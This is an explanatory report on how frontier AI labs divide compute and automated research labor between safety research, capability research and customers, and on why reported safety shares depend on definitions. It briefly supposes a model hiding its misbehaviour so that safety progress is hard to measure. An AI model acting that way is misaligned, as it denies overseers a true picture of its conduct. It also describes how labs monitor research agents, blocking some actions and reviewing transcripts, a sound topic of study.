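# How frontier AI labs divide automated research labor and compute between safety, capabilities and customers

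## What is being divided when a lab allocates AI research labor?

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. These labs depend on very large numbers of specialized chips. The work those chips do is called *compute*, and it can be measured in chip-hours, arithmetic operations or dollars spent. A lab has a limited amount of compute each week, and a chip-hour used for one purpose cannot be used for another.

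Some of a lab's chips run finished models for paying customers. Running a trained model, whether for a customer or for the lab itself, is called *inference*. Other chips are used for *capability research*, which makes models stronger through training runs, experiments and the search for better methods. A smaller number are used for *safety research*, which makes models less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside it), evaluation, and the development of monitoring methods. The newest use is running the lab's own AI agents, models that use software tools for long stretches to write code, launch experiments and read the results. The research and engineering that these agents do is called *automated research labor*. It uses inference compute, whereas the lab would once have paid people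 salaries to do the work.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that labs publicly disclose how they use their chips, adds safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse, and chips that are idle because they are spare, down or not yet switched on. In its invented example of a disclosure, capability research takes nearly two thirds of all compute, customers about a fifth, safeguard classifiers 4%, and research with little effect on capabilities another 4%, while 7% sits idle. A lab with these figures could double its apparent safety effort by counting its classifiers as "safety". Running a classifier on customer traffic is better counted as part of serving customers, while developing a better classifier is research.

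### Why agents change the decision

Labs had to divide their research effort long before they had agents, but with human staff the division shifts slowly. An interpretability researcher has spent years on the subject, may have joined the lab because of it, and may well leave if told to work on faster training runs instead. By contrast, the same model can tune a training run one day and test a monitoring method the next, and the lab only has to charge its compute to a different project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) notes that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. The amount of labor is also flexible. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) observes that copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel and around the clock for as long as there is compute to run them.

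A manager can therefore change the size of the safety effort within days, and every change has an *opportunity cost*, which is what the same compute would have earned or produced in its best alternative use.

An episode at OpenAI in August 2026 gives some idea of how quickly compute can be reassigned. On August 7 the company had preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it confined work on Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week the chips allotted to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allotment to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI concluded that compute under new restrictions "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". The episode shows that chips can be put to other uses quickly,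 but it isn't evidence that they move easily from capability research to safety, because this was training and experiment compute that went from one set of models to another.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a project in which agents worked on a safety problem: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another, and they recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute.

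Anthropic reports two large qualifications to this impressive result. It did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Much safety research has no score to measure progress by. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities for this reason, since a model that hides its misbehavior can make it hard to tell whether anything has improved. Agents also still need supervisors. At OpenAI, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and the people who intervene still have the same specialties and preferences. When a lab reassigns a thousand agents to safety, it moves compute, but whether it also moves a proportionate amount of useful research depends on the problems it has ready and the people available to judge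 the answers.

### Running the agent and running its experiments

A budget for automated research has two parts, the compute that runs the agents and the compute their experiments use. Suppose a lab asks an agent to find out whether a new monitoring method catches more sabotage than the old one. The agent reads the existing code, plans a comparison and writes a program. All of this is labor produced by inference. The agent then launches the program, which trains a dozen small models and runs both monitors on them. Running the program also uses chips, possibly far more of them, while the agent mostly waits.

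The distinction differs from the one between inference and training, because many experiments consist largely of inference. Dean and Larsen group evaluations, coding agents and the practice attempts that models make during reinforcement learning as "internal inference". Their proposed log still keeps the two parts of the budget traceable, because each agent's record points to the research jobs it launched and each job's record points back to the agent.

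Either part can be the bottleneck. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat experimental compute, inference compute and human labor as separate inputs to research, and note that a shortage of any one could hold back the rest. The size of this effect depends on whether the inputs can substitute for one another. More labor might reduce the need for experiments by improving their design and the choice of what to test, but it might not if ideas can be trusted only after a large and expensive trial.

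Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. They write effective research effort $F$ as a function of the compute available for experiments, $K$, and cognitive labor, $L$:

$$F(K,L)=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the weight of compute relative to labor. Once AI can do a researcher's job, labor is $L = H + A K_{inf}/c$, where $H$ is the human staff and $A K_{inf}/c$ is the number of agents the lab can run. That number rises with the lab's inference compute $K_{inf}$ and algorithm quality $A$, and falls with the compute $c$ that each agent needs. The important quantity is $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. Plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other if $\sigma$ is above 1,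 but the scarce input limits the total if $\sigma$ is below 1.

Their data produced two estimates of $\sigma$. The baseline estimate was 2.58. A second version, which replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a lab can run near the scale of its largest models, gave −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the two inputs have equal weight and labor increases tenfold while everything else stays the same, research effort rises about 4.6-fold when $\sigma$ is 2.58. When $\sigma$ is zero, it does not rise at all, because the additional agents have no compute to test their ideas.

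The two versions differ because chips became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, while frontier models grew so fast that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages did. Which version is right depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the models, and the data cannot settle that. There are only 27 yearly observations, from four labs between 2014 and 2024, and one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 had to be applied to every lab in every year. The estimates also rest on the assumption that AI contributed no research labor before 2025, so they describe how compute combines with people. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still calls the evidence on this bottleneck mixed.

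Guesses from people close to the subject differ widely, but they also imply that progress speeds up by much less than labor does. Anthropic has estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress by making staff more productive would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 post, disputes this and puts the requirement at about a fivefold acceleration of labor. If the same pattern holds for safety research, a safety team with many agents and few chips for experiments may be worse off than one with fewer agents and a balanced budget.

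Human attention is the third possible constraint. Anthropic writes that doing the work "now costs almost nothing in human time", though it still uses compute, and expects human review to become the bottleneck if its AI model, Claude, writes code faster than people can read it. Nobody outside the labs can say how they currently divide spending among these inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list the split between humans, data, experimental compute and inference for research among the biggest unknowns in the field.

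### How far automation has gone

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives the most detailed figures. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The count excludes other platforms, and it measures labor poorly because an agent waiting for a job to finish presumably counts the same as one that is actively working.

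Anthropic also rated its research work on a scale from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). Claude "leads" 26% of the work (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates under close direction, and none has reached AL5. The 26% is a share of work, not compute, and Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records.

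OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out a clearly specified piece of research, even one that would take a skilled researcher several days, while people continue to direct the work. In mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly cautions that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which is roughly what OpenAI could have earned by selling that inference if it had buyers.

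Both companies measured themselves using methods they chose. One outside assessment has appeared since. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and reported on November 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. This broadly agrees with Anthropic's own figures. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could speed up other developers. Such disclosures could shorten a lab's *lead*, the time a rival would need to reach the leading lab's current capability.

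All this falls short of what forecasters call the *takeoff period*, which runs from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive work. A lab is *front-loading* if it plans to use more of its safety compute early in that period than late. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each one-point gain on a standard index of AI capability has lately raised research productivity by around 9%, and that this figure would need to be about 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They add that the figure has been rising.

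### Five percent of what?

A *safety share* is the fraction of some total that goes to safety, and it means little until one knows the total. Take a lab with 100 units of compute. It spends 45 on customers, 50 on capability research and 5 on safety research. Its safety share of all compute is 5%. Its *research compute*, meaning everything it uses for research and development on safety and capabilities together, is 55 units, and its safety share of that is 9%. Now divide the research compute once more, between agents and their experiments:

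| Use | Running agents | Experiments and training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 9 | 41 | 50 |
| Safety research | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| All research | 11 | 44 | 55 |

Safety receives 2 of the 11 units that run agents, so its share of agent labor is 18%. The lab could accurately report safety's share as 5%, 9% or 18%, depending on what it measures. Real figures vary in the same way. For one week in July 2026, Anthropic reported that safety received about 6% of research compute and about 12% of the part that AI drives.

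The choice of total also determines what can change the safety share. If the lab shifts 20 units from capability research to customers, safety's share of research compute rises from 9% to 14%, even though the lab does no more safety research and safety's share of all compute stays at 5%. A *safety floor*, a rule that sets a minimum safety share, would therefore reward different behavior depending on which total it uses.

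Another question is which work belongs among the 5 units. Safety work often makes models more capable too, an effect known as *capability spillover*. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product. Dean and Larsen would count anything that improves capabilities as capability research. When compute advances safety and capability equally, Anthropic counts it as capability work, Soni reported for Reuters. Under that rule, work directed mainly at safety seems to count as safety work even when it has some spillover. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy to measure exactly, and would rather mislabel harmless work as capability research than the reverse.

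## How do labs split compute between research and customers, and who decides?

A lab has to decide how much compute research gets before it can give safety a share of it. Most of what outsiders know about that decision comes from Anthropic, which filed a Form S-1, the document a company submits to US regulators before it sells shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, which makes it a better source than a blog post. But it is written for investors, and Anthropic discloses far more in it about what its chips cost than about who gets to use them.

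### How far ahead labs buy

A lab commits to buying chips long before it decides how to use them. Anthropic links its recent growth in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* adds that the company must book much of its capacity years in advance, before it knows how much customers will use.

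Anthropic has little room to back out of most of its compute contracts. Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026), citing Reuters on a leaked draft of the filing, reports that Anthropic has committed $518 billion over a decade and owes about 80% of it whether or not customers use the capacity. The total has since grown to $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, with about half due through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Anthropic has to turn business away if the chips arrive late, and it pays for idle machines if they arrive on time but the demand doesn't.

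A few contracts are more flexible. Anthropic owes Amazon and Google minimum payments regardless of use, but it can leave its agreements with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. Anthropic can also add capacity quickly if it pays more. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic secured $5 billion of compute through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multiyear ones, and named this as a primary driver of that quarter's $567 million operating loss. Its total compute and infrastructure bill for the quarter was about $10 billion. If all of the $5 billion fell within those three months, roughly half the bill was for capacity that Anthropic had not planned far in advance.

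Anthropic has already committed the money for the rest, so moving a chip from customers to researchers changes what Anthropic gets for that money but not the size of the bill.

Fast growth makes it easier for a lab to change how it splits compute, because it can decide where new chips go without taking existing ones away from any use. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute bill rose by $6.6 billion. Based on Tom's Hardware's figures, about 21% of the increase went to serving paying customers and at least 71% to training, research and internal use.

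When a lab's total compute is growing, a team's share is also a poor guide to how much compute the team has. Suppose a safety team has 5 of a lab's 100 units of compute, and a year later it has 10 of 400. Its share has fallen from 5% to 2.5%, but it can run twice as many experiments.

AI labs can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world total indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share kept growing by a third each year from 20%, it would reach about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's supply of chips, and more of one team's gains would have to come from another team's allotment.

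### Who waits when chips run short

Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, relaying a report by Fortune, describes a coordination layer that Anthropic built to distribute work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. With such a system, no team needs its own machines, and chips that serve customers during the working day can in principle run experiments at night.

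Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides to split compute between training, research and serving customers. Anthropic does disclose that customers have regularly wanted more compute than it had to offer. Yet in the first half of 2026, it put at least 66% of its compute spending into training, research and internal use. If research and customers draw on the same compute, Anthropic could have served more customers by doing less research, so the shortage was partly its own choice.

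Labs seem to reserve compute for research mainly for commercial reasons. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. That is plausible in the market Observer describes, where good, cheaper models arrive every month and several of them do equally well at most business work. A lab that used all its chips to serve today's model would have an outdated product fairly soon. Dividing compute between customers and capability research is therefore largely a choice between revenue now and revenue later, and safety research has to compete with both for compute.

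Researchers as well as customers can run short of compute. OpenAI, for example, reportedly refused its Superalignment team's requests for chips. A customer who can't get enough capacity may go to a competitor, and the lost revenue eventually shows up in the accounts. The accounts don't show what is lost when a safety team runs only half the experiments it wanted to, so a manager trying to relieve a shortage will find it easier to see the cost of disappointing customers.

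Security concerns can also lead labs to reallocate chips, as happened when OpenAI restricted work on Astra. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model for similar reasons, according to its filing. Such decisions free compute, and whether safety research gets any of it depends on who can ask for it and has experiments ready to run.

### Who has the authority

Anthropic's leaders have unusual protection from outside investors. Under the arrangement described in the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders will control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Mint reports that four of them are enough to decide any ordinary issue. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally has the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit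 corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

Ordinary shareholders therefore couldn't force Anthropic to move chips from research to customers or to do more safety research, even if they all agreed. Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust would require more safety research either. He regards it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. These rules concern ultimate control and don't show who approves individual research teams' requests for chips.

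When a lab belongs to a larger company, the parent company first has to divide its chips between the lab and its other businesses. Google says that about half of its machine learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside customers and runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Google DeepMind shares the other half with internal uses such as recommender systems, the models that choose what to show people. Meta divides its compute between its frontier lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the recommenders behind its feeds and advertisements. Outside estimates put that split at about half and half in mid-2025. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute", and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that frontier AI's share has since grown significantly.

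SpaceX went furthest in the other direction. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, one of the two main data centers its AI lab had been using, and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the theoretical computing speed of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The lab was using the equivalent of about 615,000 in total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so SpaceX rented roughly half of its lab's compute to a direct competitor. SpaceX also plans a large expansion of the second site, which may make up for the loss. Still, the leaders of a lab inside a larger company can't count on having the same amount of compute to divide next year.

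### The known splits

The available figures cover different periods and use different definitions of both research and customers:

| Lab | Period | Split | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | More than half to research and development | Research and training, against inference for users | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About half to each | As above | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | January–June 2025 | Paying customers at most 44%, free access at most 5%, the rest at least 51% | Compute spending; "the rest" is training, research and internal use | Tom's Hardware |
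| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | Paying customers at most 27%, free access at most 7%, the rest at least 66% | As above | Tom's Hardware |
| Google | End of 2025 | DeepMind slightly under half | All of Google's AI compute; DeepMind's part includes serving its models | Epoch AI |
| Meta | Mid-2025 | Frontier AI about half, recommenders about half | All of Meta's AI compute; frontier AI includes serving | Epoch AI |

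The Google figure is an analyst's best guess, and the Meta figure comes from third parties. Neither separates research compute from customer compute. Anthropic's percentages are bounds because Tom's Hardware estimated them from accounting categories that don't exactly match how the chips were used.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the two companies with usable figures. OpenAI's research share fell between 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's rose over the following year even though its revenue grew 14-fold. Anthropic's share rose because its spending on serving customers grew only 2.3-fold. Serving became more efficient, which partly explains the smaller increase. Tom's Hardware suggests that a chip shortage also limited this spending, since Anthropic could not serve customers it had no chips for.

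The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are too different to show that Anthropic now cares more about research than OpenAI does. OpenAI's inference serves around a billion users, apparently including those who pay nothing, whereas Tom's Hardware counts Anthropic's free users separately. The figures also cover different periods and treat models that run on other companies' clouds differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that Anthropic pays for the compute when Amazon, Google or Microsoft offers Claude to its own customers, so this compute appears in Anthropic's costs. When Microsoft offered OpenAI's models to its own customers, OpenAI did not pay for the compute. Epoch AI's high estimate is that including this compute would add about 25% to OpenAI's fleet. Since all of it is inference, OpenAI's research share for 2025 would fall from about 50% to about 40%.

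A lab may lack operational control over the chips that a cloud company uses to serve the lab's models, in which case it can't reassign them to research. Epoch AI estimates that chips used this way made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, so Anthropic may have less compute to divide between research and customers than it pays for.

### From dollars to chips

Anthropic's shares are shares of spending, and a dollar doesn't always buy the same amount of computing. In 2025, according to press reports, Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute, 42% as much as OpenAI's $16.3 billion. But its data centers had about 75% as much electrical power as OpenAI's at the end of the year. Epoch AI's median estimates put its computing capacity at 68% of OpenAI's, or 1.19 million H100-equivalents against 1.74 million.

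Some of the difference comes from timing, because spending covers the whole year while the other two measures describe its last day, and Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year. Some probably comes from cheaper chips, since Anthropic relies heavily on chips that Amazon and Google design. The power figure for Anthropic also comes from a leaked OpenAI memo, and Epoch AI warns that OpenAI may be biased about a rival. The spending figure looks more reliable, because the draft prospectus gave $7.3 billion for Anthropic's computing capacity in 2025, only 7% more than the press had reported.

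The same problem arises inside a single lab. A lab might use 70 chip-hours for research at $2 each, under a long contract, and rent another 30 at $4 each to handle a surge of customers. Customers would then use 30% of the chip-hours but account for 46% of the spending. If the lab had a shared pool, it could instead assign the average price to every chip-hour, and customers would account for 30% of the spending too. The reported split can therefore change because of the accounting method, even if no chips have moved between research and customers.

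The category that contains research is also very broad. Tom's Hardware's estimate for Anthropic combines training and research with every internal use of Claude, so it counts an agent that repairs the company's billing software alongside one that designs experiments. In earlier work, Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Safety and capability teams both want this compute to try out ideas, but none of the published splits divides it between them. If Anthropic had doubled its safety research in the first half of 2026 and cut capability research by the same amount, its figures in the table would be the same.

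## How much of a lab's research compute goes to safety now?

Anthropic appears to be the only lab that has published the share of its research compute that goes to safety. It reported that safety work used about 6% of its research compute from July 13 to July 20, 2026. Within AI-driven research, safety's share was about 12%. Anthropic released these figures in September, along with measurements of how much research its AI does and how well the company oversees its agents. It expects all of these numbers to change if labs agree to slow down together. Anthropic says it tracks compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

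Even 6% is a lot of compute at Anthropic's scale. Safety work used very roughly $400 million of compute in the third quarter, or 4% of the company's $10 billion compute bill, if the week in July was typical and about two thirds of the bill went to training, research and internal use. The real amount could be quite different, because two thirds is a lower bound for the first half of the year and includes internal use that isn't research.

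### What the 12% means

Press accounts disagree about what the second figure, 12%, measures. Soni, Mint and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* all treat it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. The Israeli newspaper Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* says this most explicitly. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, which appeared five weeks after the others, says that AI-driven research as a whole made up 12% of research compute.

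The first reading is almost certainly right. According to Soni, Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counts ties between safety and capability as capability work. That rule can understate safety's share, but it wouldn't affect a measure of how much of the research AI drives.

Ghaffary gives a different account in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writing that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. This is misleading because the percentages are of research compute, not all compute, and because monitoring is only one of the things a lab might call safety work. The mistake is understandable, since Anthropic covers the monitoring of its agents in the same post, but as a separate measurement.

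Taken together, the two percentages also limit how much of Anthropic's research compute AI can drive. If AI-driven research used more than about half of it, a 12% safety share there would push the overall share above 6% even if the rest of the research included no safety work at all. Suppose AI-driven research used a quarter. Safety's share of the remaining three quarters would then be

$$\frac{6\% - 0.25 \times 12\%}{0.75} = 4\%$$

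Safety's share of compute is larger where AI drives the research. Anthropic's safety researchers may hand more of their work to agents than its capabilities researchers do. Or a few enormous training runs, which people launch, may account for much of the capabilities compute and very little of the AI-driven part. Only the first explanation would mean that safety research has gained more from automation. The figure also doesn't mean that 12% of Anthropic's agents work on safety, since AI-driven compute may include the experiments that agents launch as well as the agents themselves.

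A single week is a short sample. The safety share falls when a large training run starts and rises during testing before a release, even if the lab's priorities haven't changed. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute, so a compute share is an imperfect measure of how much a lab invests in safety. Anthropic also acknowledges that labs have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-produced work carries risks. It plans to have outside evaluators monitor figures like these from inside the company.

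Whether the figure is "conservative" also depends on what counts as safety research. Dean and Larsen propose a stricter rule that excludes any project with capability spillover, and under that rule Anthropic's share would probably be below 6%.

### What counts as safety work

Alignment training is probably the hardest work to classify, because it also makes a better product. When a team runs an experiment to compare two training methods, one can at least ask what the experiment was mainly for. But a lab also does alignment training whenever it produces a new model, and that single job serves both purposes. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by late November Anthropic was changing its reinforcement learning environments and its pre-training data, the material a model first learns from, to improve alignment. Choosing the data with alignment in mind does not make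 all of pre-training safety work. Anthropic could count just the compute it used to choose the data, or the extra compute that the new data added to the run, which might be zero.

Interpretability is easier to classify. Researchers run a model on chosen inputs, record what happens inside it, and often train smaller models to make sense of the recordings. The findings may help build better models, but most people would still call the work safety research. People disagree more about its value. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit and a panel of experts grade AI companies, records reviewers' doubts about interpretability because "detection is not prevention". A safety share doesn't reflect that disagreement, because it counts every chip-hour labeled safety equally.

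Labs also test for dangerous capabilities, to find out whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. A fair test has to bring out the best the model can do. The testers may give it better tools, let it make many attempts or train it further on the task, and all of these can also make a model more useful for ordinary work. Whether the tests count as safety might then depend on what the lab does with the tools and training data afterwards. One could also argue for leaving routine tests out of the safety total. A lab that has promised to test every model before release can't sell a model without testing it, so the tests are part of launching a product, as crash tests are part of selling a car.

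Some work on misuse safeguards falls between developing a classifier and running it for customers. Before a release, a lab might have agents attack a new classifier for days to find requests that get past it. This testing is mostly inference, as is running the classifier on real traffic, but it reasonably counts as safety research because its purpose is to improve the safeguard.

Security has a weaker claim to count as safety research. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that Claude is helping to write replacements for third-party software. Anthropic has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. If these measures stop someone from stealing a dangerous model, they prevent harm. But they also protect trade secrets, which Anthropic would want to do even if its models were harmless.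 Finding a server vulnerability is also engineering, and it doesn't teach anyone how to make a model behave.

Live monitoring of agents may become the largest of these uses of compute, since it grows with the amount of work the agents do. According to Mint, an online monitor checks every action by Anthropic's research agents before they can carry it out. In August it analyzed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or a little over 21,000. A second system examines records of the agents' activity afterwards, partly to catch problems that develop gradually across several agents. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. Business Today reports that it flags one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies that it examines roughly 50 to 100 million a week.

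Running tens of thousands of agents without monitors would be reckless, so in one sense the compute used for monitoring is safety compute. But monitoring is part of operating agents, not research, and most of the agents' compute goes to capability work. If a lab counts monitoring as safety, the compute it attributes to safety rises slightly with every agent it adds to capability research. Dean and Larsen avoid this by giving monitoring its own category in their proposed log, which links each monitoring job to the work it monitors. With such a log, a lab could count the compute used to monitor capability agents as part of capability research.

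### One week of jobs under two definitions

The table below shows how much these choices matter for an invented lab that uses 1,000 units of research compute in a week. The narrow definition covers only research whose main purpose is safety, while the broad one covers anything that makes harm less likely.

| Job | Compute | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments and training runs for the next model | 840 | Capability | Capability |
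| Alignment training of the next model | 50 | Capability | Safety |
| Experiments on supervising stronger models | 12 | Safety | Safety |
| Interpretability | 8 | Safety | Safety |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 20 | Safety | Safety |
| Development of a misuse classifier | 10 | Safety | Safety |
| Agents that look for holes in the lab's security | 25 | Operations | Safety |
| Live monitoring of research agents | 35 | Operations | Safety |
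| **Safety share of research compute** | **1,000** | **5%** | **16%** |

The lab can report a safety share of 5% or 16% for the same week, depending on what it counts as safety. Adding alignment training to the narrow definition doubles the share from 5% to 10%. Anthropic's rule for work that serves both purposes equally could therefore change its 6% figure substantially if much of its compute goes to such work.

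The broad share is also a poor guide to how much safety research the lab does. Suppose the lab cancels all four projects that count under both definitions and gives their 50 units to capability research. Its broad share would still be 11%, although the only safety work left would be alignment training, security and monitoring. If its engineers instead invented an equally effective monitor that used half the compute, and the lab used the saving for capability research, the broad share would fall from 16% to about 14%.

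Excluding security and monitoring from the lab's total research compute matters much less, raising the narrow share only from 5% to 5.3%.

A lab could avoid most of this confusion by publishing the compute for each kind of work, so that readers could add up the categories they care about. Dean and Larsen propose a coarser split, mainly by whether research improves capabilities. But they would have both people and AI systems classify the jobs, and the lab would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capability research, with larger projects more likely to be picked. Readers could then see what kinds of work the lab had put under that label, even before outsiders checked its records.

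### What is known about the other labs

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published what share of their research compute goes to safety. The closest figure for OpenAI covers only its former Superalignment team, which reportedly received 1 to 2% of the company's compute. In September Anthropic suggested that other labs publish comparable measurements regularly. Until they do, outsiders have to infer the size of a lab's safety effort from what it publishes, whom it employs and how experts rate it.

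*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke had a Gemini model estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, rounded the safety probability to a yes or no, and then used a regression to estimate how each company's safety share had changed over time.

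The trend was upward at OpenAI, slightly upward at DeepMind and clearly downward at Anthropic. This surprised Finke, who had started from the common view that Anthropic does the most for safety. Finke concluded that someone judging only by current output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally. The data are too weak to support that conclusion, because the confidence intervals for the companies overlap or nearly do. A blog post on a company's front page also isn't equivalent to an entry in an index of papers, and the count gives the same weight to a project that needed a few chip-hours as to one that needed a million. Finke also suggests that Anthropic's decline may have occurred because the people who build products such as Claude Code started to publish more.

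One reader of a cross-post of the essay pointed out that the count missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear only on a separate alignment site. Finke agreed to add them in a later version. Another reader noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which makes its safety share look smaller.

The same reader objected, more fundamentally, that frontier labs rarely publish research that would help anyone build a stronger model. Finke had expected successful results to appear after about six months. The objection has merit, since a count of publications leaves out work that a lab keeps secret. If labs publish a larger part of their safety research than of their capability research, safety's share of publications will be higher than its share of the actual work. A falling share of publications could mean that a lab does less safety research,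 or only that it now publishes more of its other research.

Finke regards the Future of Life Institute's index as a much better version of the same exercise, but it measures something else. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to June 3 on nine companies across 37 indicators. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, using their own weights, and the index averages their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

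Two of the indicators directly concern safety research, one covering a company's own technical work and the other its support for outside researchers. Both belong to the existential safety area, in which Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, DeepMind got a D and every other company failed. No indicator measures the share of compute that goes to safety. The other areas include whistleblower protection, watermarking and military use, so a company could raise its overall grade a good deal without doing more safety research. The index attributes Anthropic's lead partly to its relatively strong transparency, so a secretive lab with a large safety team would presumably get a lower grade than it deserved.

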